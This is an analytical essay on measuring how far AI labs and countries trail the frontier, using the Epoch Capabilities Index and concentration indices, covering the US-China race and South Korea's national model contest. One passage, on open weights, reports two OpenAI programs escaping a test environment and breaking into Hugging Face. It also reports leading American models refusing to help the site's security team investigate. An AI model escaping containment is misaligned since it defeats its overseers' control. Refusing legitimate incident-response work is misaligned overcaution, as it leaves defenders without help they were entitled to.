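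The index also does not show how much a country would lose if its largest lab closed. Two labs with 60 and 40 percent of a country's compute score 5,200, the same as four labs with 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent. Without its largest lab, the country with two labs would still have one with 40 percent of the original compute, while the country with four would have three left, each with 10 percent, unless someone reassigned the closed lab's chips.

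Labs can also depend on the same suppliers, which an index of labs does not measure. Akimitsu calculates an index of 8,100 for the advanced packaging that joins processors and memory into AI chips, because the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90 percent of it. The index for the machines that print the most advanced chips is about 10,000, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker. A country with five equal labs would have an index of only 2,000, even if all five depended on the same factory for chips.

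## Measuring how far each lab is behind the best model

A lab's distance from the frontier can be measured as time. If a lab's best model today is about as good as the world's best model was in March, the lab's lag is the number of months since March. To calculate lags for many labs, analysts need a single scale for all models and an estimate of how fast the best score on that scale rises.

### One scale for many benchmarks

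A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers report results on different benchmarks, and an old benchmark stops being useful once the best models score close to 100 percent. Educators face a similar problem when students take different exams. They can solve it with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates student ability and exam difficulty together.

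The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to AI models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that model *m* should get on benchmark *b*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, its ECI score, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope, α_b, sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

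The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, the expected scores are 59 and 72 percent. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty more sharply than WeirdML does, but it is little help in comparing models far above or below that level, since they all score near 100 percent or zero.

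Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using only benchmark results and not release dates, developers or training compute. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 percent to qualify.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, which fixes the scale for every other score. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

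### From points to months

The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. That was when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. With this rate, the conversion is simple:

lag in months = point gap / 14 × 12

The Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with a score of 157.33. The best model then available, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.48. The gap of 5.15 points converts to a lag of 4.4 months.

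The uncertainty is large compared with the estimated lag. The 90 percent interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, so even with Fable 5's score held fixed, the lag could be anywhere from 2.4 to 6.6 months.

Converting points to months also depends on how fast models are improving. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and at that pace the same 5.15 points would take more than ten months to gain. The rate may now be changing again. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The earlier trend line, extended to that date, reaches about 168, and 174 is at the top of its 90 percent range. One model can't establish a new trend, but if frontier models are now improving faster, each point corresponds to less time.

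Some analysts compare a model with the trend line instead of the best model, so a lab can be ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1.6 points above the line when it came out in April 2026, which put it 1.4 months ahead. Kimi K3 was 5.2 months behind the line and 4.4 months behind Fable 5. The gap to the line was larger because the line had kept rising since early June, when a lab last released a record-breaking model.

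### Looking back and looking ahead

"Six months behind" can mean that a lab now has the capability the leader had six months ago (a backward-looking gap), or that it will need six months to reach the capability the leader has now (a forward-looking gap).

If both labs improve steadily, the backward-looking gap is the point gap divided by the leader's speed, and the forward-looking gap is the point gap divided by the follower's speed. In the invented country from the first section, lab B ended the year with a backward-looking gap of eight months but a forward-looking gap of about nineteen, because it was improving at less than half lab A's speed. A forecaster who assumed B would need eight months to reach A's year-end level would underestimate the time by about eleven months.

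The two gaps can differ even when both labs are equally fast, because models improve in jumps. Before Fable 5.2, the highest ECI score was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2, OpenAI's backward-looking gap was zero, since no rival had reached 169 before it did. But OpenAI was now five points behind, and gaining five points would take 4.3 months at 14 points a year.

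This may also explain a discrepancy in Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026. But the average gap in points was 8, which converts to about seven months. The four-month figure presumably counts back to when closed models reached the same level. OpenAI's best score rose by 6.6 points between December 2025 and April 2026, a rate of about 18 points a year, so closed models had covered those points faster than usual.

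### Why a lab's lag rises and then drops

Between releases, a lab's best score doesn't change, so its backward-looking gap grows by one month every month. When the lab releases a better model, the gap usually drops.

A lab's backward-looking gap grows until the lab improves its best score, even if the leader releases nothing better. GPT-4 held the highest ECI score for about a year after March 2023. According to Epoch AI, that was the longest lead on record, and the second longest was a little over three months. From August 2023, Anthropic's best score was about five points lower than GPT-4's. That difference stayed the same for the next six months, but the backward-looking gap grew from about five months to nearly twelve. Claude 3 Opus then closed the gap by scoring slightly higher than GPT-4.

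Meta had the largest recent drop in its gap to the best model. By early April 2026, its best model on the index was a year old, and rivals had passed that model's level in September 2024, so Meta was 18.8 months behind. When it released Muse Spark on 8 April, the gap fell to 4.6 months.

Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026 give the following ranges for the previous twelve months. Each gap is the time since a rival first released a model that scored at least as high as the lab's best.

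| Lab | Smallest gap, months | Largest gap, months | Gap on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 7.3 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| xAI | 3.0 | 10.1 | 6.8 |
| Moonshot | 4.4 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| Alibaba | 4.5 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek | 5.5 | 12.3 | 6.8 |
| Meta | 4.6 | 18.8 | 6.8 |

The measured lag for any of these labs depends on the date, so a single figure needs a date attached. DeepSeek looked more than twice as far behind just before its April 2026 release as it had after a release in September 2025. An average over several releases is less likely to mislead, as is a comparison that measures each of two labs on the day it released its latest model.

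### The gap between the United States and China

A country's lag is measured the same way, using the best model from any of its labs. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model that set the world's highest score in that period was American.

The same kind of calculation with the September 2026 data gives an average of 6.3 months for January to August 2026, with a range of 4.4 to 9.4. The average is slightly smaller than before, but well within the uncertainty of the scores. The national gap varies less than most individual labs' gaps because a release from any of several Chinese labs can reduce it. Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba each reduced it at least once in those eight months.

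Yet Stanford HAI's AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", on the grounds that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. This figure comes from Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings similar to those of chess players. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will win:

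chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

If the leading model has a rating of about 1,500, a lead of 2.7 percent is about 40 points. With that lead, the formula predicts that voters will prefer the leading model's answer 56 percent of the time, which is close to half. The description is reasonable for the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask.

But the percentage means very little, because Arena's ratings have no natural zero either. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave the predicted votes unchanged but reduce the 2.7 percent to 1.6 percent.

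A small lead among voters also doesn't imply a small lag. In mid-March 2026, the best American model had an ECI of 158.6 and the best Chinese model 148.2. American labs had passed 148.2 with GPT-5 in August 2025, so China was about seven months behind. Many everyday questions are probably easy enough for both models to answer well, while their scores still differ on the hardest benchmarks. The ECI doesn't include Arena-style ratings because its method needs scores between 0 and 100 percent.

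### Which tests, and which models

The choice of benchmark can change which model is ahead. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall ECI when it came out and led in mathematics, but it scored 164 on software engineering, compared with 167 for Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A lag in one field can also differ from the overall lag. On cybersecurity tests, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed ones (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). On another scale, the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American proprietary model within 93 days (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

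Developers also choose which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Epoch AI adds its own tests and results from independent leaderboards to limit the effect of this selection.

It is harder to correct for labs that train their models to score highly on well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Most leading Chinese models have open weights, so China's true lag may be longer than the index suggests. Held-out tests, whose questions the developers have never seen, are a better check. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used them in its 2026 evaluations.

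Scores also change after release, because each new set of results can alter the estimates for every model. Muse Spark's ECI fell from 155.1 in Epoch AI's May 2026 data to 152.6 in September, a drop equivalent to about two months of progress, although the model itself had not changed. A forecaster should therefore compare scores from the same version of the index. Since November, Epoch AI has used a Bayesian model that makes it easier to compare models directly (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). This method gave GPT-6 Astra a 72 percent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, so even the top-ranked model may not be the most capable.

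Unreleased models cause a different error. RANE (2026) points out that public comparisons with Kimi K3 in July 2026 left out Anthropic's Mythos because Anthropic had not released it publicly. If an American lab keeps its best model private for three months and a Chinese lab releases its own immediately, the Chinese lag will appear three months shorter than it is. Governments can also delay releases. According to Fortune (2026), the US government temporarily put export controls on Mythos and Fable and at first told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners.

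A lab's internal scores don't solve this problem. Anthropic has its own version of Epoch AI's index, but that version relies mostly on private benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones.

### How many labs are close to the frontier

The most useful count for a forecaster is the number of labs within a stated distance of the world's best model. Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026 support two ways of calculating that distance. One uses the dates when rivals reached each lab's level. The other takes each lab's gap to Claude Fable 5 in points and converts it to time at 14 points a year.

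| Lab | Country | Best ECI score | Months behind, by date | Months behind, by points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | United States | 161.7 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | China | 157.3 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 157.1 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | China | 156.4 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| xAI | United States | 156.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | China | 155.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
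| Meta | United States | 155.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Z.ai | China | 152.0 | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| Thinking Machines | United States | 150.2 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| MiniMax | China | 147.8 | 12.8 | 12.6 |
| Nvidia | United States | 143.1 | 17.1 | 16.6 |
| Mistral | France | 142.5 | 20.5 | 17.1 |

This assigns Google DeepMind to its parent company's country. The counts are then:

| Distance from the best model | United States, by date | China, by date | United States, by points | China, by points |
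|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 months | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Within 6 months | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Within 12 months | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The two methods give the same result at three and twelve months. The six-month count by date depends heavily on when it is taken, because Moonshot, Google DeepMind and Alibaba were all 5.9 months behind. Without new releases, all three would have dropped out of the count within a week, leaving only Anthropic and OpenAI.

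The three-month count covers the labs that could take the lead with an ordinary release. Labs four to six months behind need a bigger jump. Kimi K3 scored 6.3 points higher than Moonshot's previous best model. Another improvement of that size would have put Moonshot in the lead, ahead of Claude Fable 5, if Anthropic and OpenAI had released nothing better in the meantime.

Fable 5.2 then beat the previous record of 169, which left every other lab at least five points behind on 9 November. Measured by points, Anthropic was therefore the only lab in the world within three months of the best model.

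## The United States and China in late 2026

No Chinese lab has held the world record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since at least 2023, but several are only months behind. In the United States, a few companies with very large budgets take the lead in turn. China has far less computing power, and the lead among Chinese labs moves between start-ups and large technology firms.

### The United States

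Anthropic took the record from OpenAI in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2. These are some of the models that have set the record since 2023:

| Date | Lab | Model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 |
| March 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 |
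| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |

Google, usually counted as the third leader, held the record in late 2025, and its AI division had more computing power at the end of that year than any American lab except OpenAI. Those are better reasons for putting it in the leading group than its scores in September, when its best model was at 157.1, more than four points below OpenAI's and less than a point above xAI's.

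xAI, which is now part of the rocket company SpaceX, and Meta were close behind Google in September, with the start-up Thinking Machines and the chipmaker Nvidia much further back. Google and Meta have since released newer models, Gemini 4 and Muse Wonder, so the order behind Anthropic and OpenAI may have changed.

New American labs are still appearing. One of them, Nvidia-backed Reflection, released an open model in October to compete with Chinese open models, according to Peng (2026) in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*.

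Amazon and Microsoft also make their own models, but at the frontier they mainly supply computing power to other labs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies. OpenAI's comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic, which is ahead of Google, rents chips mainly from Google and Amazon.

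The cloud companies increasingly pay for those chips with borrowed money. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* reports that free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026 for Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle combined. In those six months the five companies raised a net $163 billion in debt, mostly through long-term bonds, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025.

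OpenAI and Anthropic spend more than they earn, so they also need investors. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press.

### China

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, had China's best model on 1 September. When it released Kimi K3 in July, independent evaluators ranked the model third on a leading capability index, behind two American systems (Cain, *China has subverted the AI race*, 2026).

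Five Chinese labs were within about a year of the world's best model in September:

| Lab | Origin | Best ECI score | When it led China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Start-up | 157.3 | From July 2026 |
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud company | 156.4 | At some point in the first half of 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Hedge fund | 155.2 | Early 2025 |
| Z.ai | Tsinghua University | 152.0 | At some point in the first half of 2026 |
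| MiniMax | Start-up | 147.8 | Not in 2026 |

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. In late April 2026 it released V4, its first model with more than a trillion parameters (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*). Alibaba had passed a trillion parameters seven months earlier, and DeepSeek apparently did not regain the Chinese lead with V4.

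Z.ai's GLM-5.2 attracted a lot of attention in June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes it as matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. A few weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.

China's leading group also looked different a few years ago. *LLM History Series*, an online history of language models, includes the search company Baidu and the start-up 01.AI among the country's main developers, but neither had a model near the top in September.

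Many other Chinese companies release models but have never led the country on the ECI. The largest is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Its chatbot, Doubao, has 345 million monthly users, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. ByteDance's video generator, Seedance, is among the best in the world. Tencent, best known for games and messaging, makes the Hunyuan models, and Baidu still develops Ernie. Gul also lists Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun and Baichuan.

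The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three more newcomers from outside the AI industry: the phone maker Xiaomi, the food-delivery company Meituan and the games studio miHoyo.

A lab's absence from the ECI doesn't prove its models are weak. Companies that build models mainly for their own apps have less reason to publish the benchmark results the index needs. ByteDance in particular could be stronger than its absence suggests.

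### Who pays in China, and for what

Rhodium Group surveyed 13 Chinese companies, including cloud providers, telecoms firms and two AI labs. It expects their spending on AI infrastructure to double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026. American companies will spend around $800 billion on data centres in the same year, so the Chinese total is about 17 percent of the American one.

Chinese companies are running short of cash as well. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Their older businesses, such as online shopping and advertising, depend on Chinese households, which are spending more cautiously. The companies rely on bank loans and share sales, and have not yet turned to the bond market. Rhodium Group concludes that further expansion probably depends on the stock market staying strong.

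The independent labs work with much smaller sums. DeepSeek is raising at least $12 billion in a round backed by Tencent. Peng says it would be one of the largest private rounds ever raised by an AI company. At its July to September rate, Anthropic spends $12 billion on compute and infrastructure in less than four months.

Chinese companies also own only a small share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 they held just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading chips sold in recent years. Each of the top American cloud companies held more, and the Chinese share has been falling.

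China is less constrained by buildings and electricity than by AI chips. Everlyn and colleagues put its data-centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. That is about 43 percent of America's capacity, a far higher ratio than for chips. Much of China's capacity runs ordinary computing, and the country's largest cloud company leases a fifth of it.

Most leading Chinese labs still train on Nvidia hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese chips have never been the main type used by the country's leading developers. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) gives a best guess that labs often use domestic chips to run finished models but rarely to pre-train large ones.

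One exception is GLM-Image, an image generator that Z.ai trained entirely on Chinese chips. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reports that a growing number of labs are trying to move earlier stages of training onto such chips.

Some of the Nvidia chips reach China despite American export rules. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips have ended up there. Its evidence includes trade statistics showing that the servers China imports through Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Both practices make China's total hard to estimate, and ownership figures understate what its labs can use.

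### The argument that China's strength is its number of labs

Gul argues in *Fortune* (November 2026) that China may end up with many labs that each beat their American counterparts at something different, as ByteDance has done in video. Gul thinks a single Chinese company may never overtake OpenAI or Anthropic, although most commentators want to know when one will.

Having many labs is supposed to give China two advantages. If one or two companies fail badly, others will keep the country near the frontier. Foreign observers are also surprised more often, because strong models come from unlikely labs.

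The ECI scores from September provide a rough check on the first advantage. The table below shows how far each country's top score would fall without its best labs, converted into months of progress at 14 points a year.

| Labs removed | Best remaining score, United States | Months lost | Best remaining score, China | Months lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 162.5 | – | 157.3 | – |
| Best lab | 161.7 | 0.7 | 156.4 | 0.8 |
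| Best two | 157.1 | 4.6 | 155.2 | 1.8 |
| Best three | 156.2 | 5.4 | 152.0 | 4.5 |

Losing one lab would have set either country back less than a month. Losing two would have set the United States back further than China, because the United States had two labs well ahead of the rest, while China's top three were close together. So Gul is right that China could better withstand two failures, at least in September and as long as the remaining labs carried on as before. The United States has since become more dependent on a single lab. Without Fable 5.2, the best American score in November would have been 169, a setback of more than four months.

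But the American field is broader than Gul implies. In September, more American than Chinese labs had a model within a year of the world's best, and Kauk's count of developers on OpenRouter also put the United States ahead. Gul's claim that "dozens" of Chinese companies have competitive models is plausible only if "competitive" is defined loosely or if specialised models such as video generators count.

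The top position is about equally contested in the two countries. Three American labs held the world record at some point in the year to September 2026, and three Chinese labs held the lead within China at some point between January and August. Gul calls Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai minor players in China. They are small next to Alibaba or ByteDance, but they are three of the country's four best labs on the ECI.

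The evidence for surprise is mixed. DeepSeek is the best example, since few people outside China had heard of it before it shook American stock markets in early 2025. Xiaomi, a weaker example, released its first MiMo models in 2025 and had nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's usage within a year. But usage also depends on price, and Xiaomi has not had China's best model, so its popularity was more surprising than its models' capabilities.

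Meituan released its first LongCat models in 2025, so Gul is wrong to say that the company entered the race in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0. Shen included a preview of LongCat 2.0 in a list of models published on 17 June. Someone who followed Chinese releases closely would have had most of a year's warning.

Gul also says that Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 without any Nvidia hardware, a claim that comes from Meituan itself. The company says it trained the trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, at least one Chinese lab can train a large model without American chips, which matters more than Meituan's popularity on OpenRouter.

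### Too little compute for so many labs

The main objection to Gul's argument is that China divides a small supply of chips among many labs. ChinaTalk's central estimate for the whole country is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which would support one lab of OpenAI's size, with some left over, but not ten.

Suppose China's AI chips were divided equally among ten developers: Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Xiaomi and Meituan. Each would have 280,000 H100-equivalents, which is 16 percent of OpenAI's total and less than half of xAI's. The actual division is surely much less equal, and a start-up such as Moonshot probably has less than this average. Other companies and public bodies also need chips.

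Under Greenblatt's equation for software progress, from the first section, a lab with as many researchers as OpenAI but 16 percent of its research compute would progress at about 44 percent of OpenAI's pace. At that pace, the Chinese labs would fall further behind every year.

That hasn't happened. China's average lag in the first eight months of 2026 was no longer than in the three years before. The equation may give too much weight to compute, or the Chinese labs may use compute more efficiently. They can also copy published methods and distil American models, which would explain both why they stay close behind and why none of them gets in front.

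If copying is an important part of the explanation, China's position depends on continued access to American work. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation. That would be a setback, but the gap briefly exceeded nine months earlier in 2026. According to Axios, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, in June put America's lead at six to nine months.

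Chinese developers are more optimistic. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have a model equal to Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year. No Chinese lab had reached that level when ChinaTalk published the article, after the release of Kimi K3. Even if one does by the end of December, it will match a model that Anthropic had in the first half of the year.

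Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* argues that China needs only enough domestic compute to keep working if foreign supplies become harder to get, not a chip as good as Nvidia's. That may be enough to follow the American labs closely, but it seems less likely to put China in the lead, because those labs are adding compute so quickly. Creative Strategies names advanced chip production and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as China's largest gaps.

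### How the two structures came about

The first reason for the difference is that American labs can raise money from very large private investors, the stock market and, through their cloud suppliers, the bond market. A few companies can therefore spend more on training and research than newcomers can match. New labs such as Thinking Machines and Reflection can still enter, but they have to raise billions of dollars just to catch up with a frontier that keeps moving.

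Large technology companies also made different choices in the two countries. Google and Meta built their own leading labs, but Microsoft and Amazon supplied much of their computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic. In China, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance developed their own model families. As a result, China had more large developers, each supported by a profitable business. Tencent's investment in DeepSeek is a step towards the American pattern.

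Some smaller Chinese labs started with unusual advantages. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2015. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that such trading firms often run their own data centres and use machine learning to develop investment strategies. High-Flyer therefore had relevant skills and equipment before it had a language model.

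Open weights then let other companies enter without starting from scratch. In the autumn of 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and a month later OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how Chinese labs rushed to build their own models and how open-weight models soon became central to their efforts.

Giving models away also helped Chinese labs find users abroad. Cain describes an incident in July 2026 in which two OpenAI programs escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts open models. The leading American models refused to help Hugging Face's security team investigate, because their safety rules covered hacking of any kind, so the team downloaded and used Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

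The Chinese government could change this. Xi Jinping expressed support for open source in a speech in July, days after the release of Kimi K3, but ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses whether that commitment will last. ChinaTalk also cites a Reuters report from earlier that month that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. If the labs had to keep their best models closed at home as well, new entrants would have much less to build on.

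Local governments in China have added to the number of companies. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) reports that more than thirty provincial governments support their own preferred AI firms, and that some back companies based in other provinces. Anhui province's AI plan gives competition with other regions as the reason for its investments and doesn't mention national security. A company that would have closed for lack of private money may survive because a province wants its own leading AI company.

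Lin considers market forces as important as state direction in China's rise, and thinks the two often conflict. Competition is so severe that Chinese commentators call it *neijuan*, or involution, a struggle that exhausts everyone without benefiting anyone. The price war that ByteDance began in 2024 was still going on two years later, when DeepSeek made a 75 percent price cut for V4-Pro permanent. Such cuts bring in customers but leave little profit to spend on chips, and they have already driven out some mid-sized firms.

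Companies also poach one another's researchers, which is easy when the whole industry is within a two-hour flight. These researchers bring knowledge of their former lab's methods, which probably helps explain why the leading Chinese labs have such similar scores. This shared knowledge also makes the labs less independent than a list of company names would suggest.

Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, gives the state a larger role than Lin does, but mainly as a provider of shared resources. Yu quotes an official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." The state provides power stations, data centres in the west of the country, university places for AI students and a protected market for domestic chips. These lower costs for many labs at once without favouring any one of them.

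The Chinese state doesn't appear ready to give any one lab the money to match OpenAI. Rhodium Group expects that even a more aggressive public investment programme would mostly fund chips. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, industry constraints and government policy are pushing Chinese developers to compete in other ways. A lab that can't afford the world's largest training run can still try to make the cheapest model, the best video generator or the most useful product for factories, and a country with many such labs may do well in all of these without raising its national frontier.

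## Countries with one or a few labs

Mistral was the only French lab in the September 2026 comparison, so a forecast for France is largely a forecast for Mistral, which was about 17 months behind the world's best model in points. Canada depends on Cohere in much the same way. By contrast, losing its best lab at that time would have set the United States back by less than a month.

Stanford HAI credits France and Canada with one notable model each in 2025. Nobody can fit a useful trend to numbers that small. One more release would have doubled either country's count, and postponing a December launch to January could have reduced it to zero.

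A forecaster learns more from news about the company: whether it can pay for its next training run, whether it still wants to train its own models, and whether its owners might sell. Each of these can move the national figure by a large amount at once. Suppose a country's only strong lab has a score of 140, and the runner-up has 125. A forecaster considers four possibilities for the next year:

| What happens to the leading lab | Probability | Change in the country's best score |
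|---|---|---|
| It releases its next model on schedule | 60% | +14 |
| It raises far more money than expected and trains a much larger model | 15% | +22 |
| It delays its next model beyond the end of the year | 15% | 0 |
| A foreign company buys it | 10% | −15 |

The average change is a gain of about 10 points, but a forecast of 7 to 13 points would miss all four outcomes. Real outcomes would have some spread around each of the four numbers, though the forecast should still have several separate peaks.

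A foreign takeover of a country's one strong lab lowers that country's score only if the forecaster assigns labs to their parent company's country. Anyone writing a forecasting question about such a country therefore needs to state how labs are assigned to countries.

### How much South Korea depends on LG

In early 2026, South Korea seemed to have only one or a few labs. Stanford HAI had counted five notable South Korean models for 2025, four from LG AI Research, part of the LG industrial group, and one from the internet company Naver. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 6,800, or 1.5 effective labs.

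Stanford HAI's count of South Korean models was too low. *"韓 모델 또 누락"…'AI 3강' 노린 정부, 스탠포드 지표 정조준* (장, 2026) reports that Stanford HAI raised it from five to eight after the South Korean science ministry and the news site ZDNet Korea asked for a check. The three added models came from the start-up Upstage, the telecoms company SK Telecom and the games company NCSoft's AI business, NC AI. LG's share of the models fell from 80 to 50 percent, and the effective number of labs rose to 3.2.

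Something similar had happened two years earlier, when Stanford HAI's 2024 report credited South Korea with no foundation models and the ministry replied with a list of five, each from a different company. 장 notes that South Korean developers publish their work in very different ways, which makes it hard for foreign analysts to find everything.

The American and Chinese counts may also have been too low. 吳 (2026), in *美中稱霸全球AI市場 韓國K-AI四大企業競逐核心模型*, gives later totals of 59 for the United States and 35 for China, up from 50 and 30. Three missing models would hardly change the picture of the United States, but in South Korea they determined whether the country appeared to have one dominant lab or several.

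### The contest for a national model

The South Korean government has been choosing among these labs since June 2025, when it launched a contest to develop a national foundation model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The state gives the winners of each round computing power.

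| Date | Decision | Teams remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The ministry selects LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI | 5 |
| January 2026 | It eliminates Naver Cloud and NC AI | 3 |
| February 2026 | It admits the start-up Motif Technologies | 4 |
| August 2026 | It eliminates Motif | 3 |
| February 2027 (planned) | It chooses two finalists | 2 |

Entrants must develop their models from scratch, from the data to pre-training. This rule caused a dispute in the first round, when critics pointed out that Naver Cloud's model processed images with a component that Alibaba had trained. The ministry decided that the model didn't meet its standard of independence. For the second round, it raised the points for independence and practical usefulness from 10 to 15, according to 서 (2026), *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*.

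The rule makes South Korean labs less dependent on foreign ones, but it also prevents them from building on Chinese open weights, which is the cheapest way to catch up. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, acknowledged in September that many South Korean companies already use Chinese open-weight models.

서 also gives the highest score in each part of the second round:

| Judged by | Points available | Highest scorer | Highest score | Average of the four teams |
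|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 25 | Motif | 11.9 | 9.5 |
| A government agency's own benchmarks | 15 | SK Telecom | 13.4 | 13.1 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | LG | 29.5 | 28.8 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | SK Telecom | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | LG | 7.6 | 7.0 |

Upstage didn't come first in any part but still advanced.

### Why the best model lost

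The Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one score. On the version the ministry used, Motif's model scored 47, Upstage's 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31, as 서 (2026) reports in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두*. According to the ministry, no model from outside the United States and China scored higher than Motif's.

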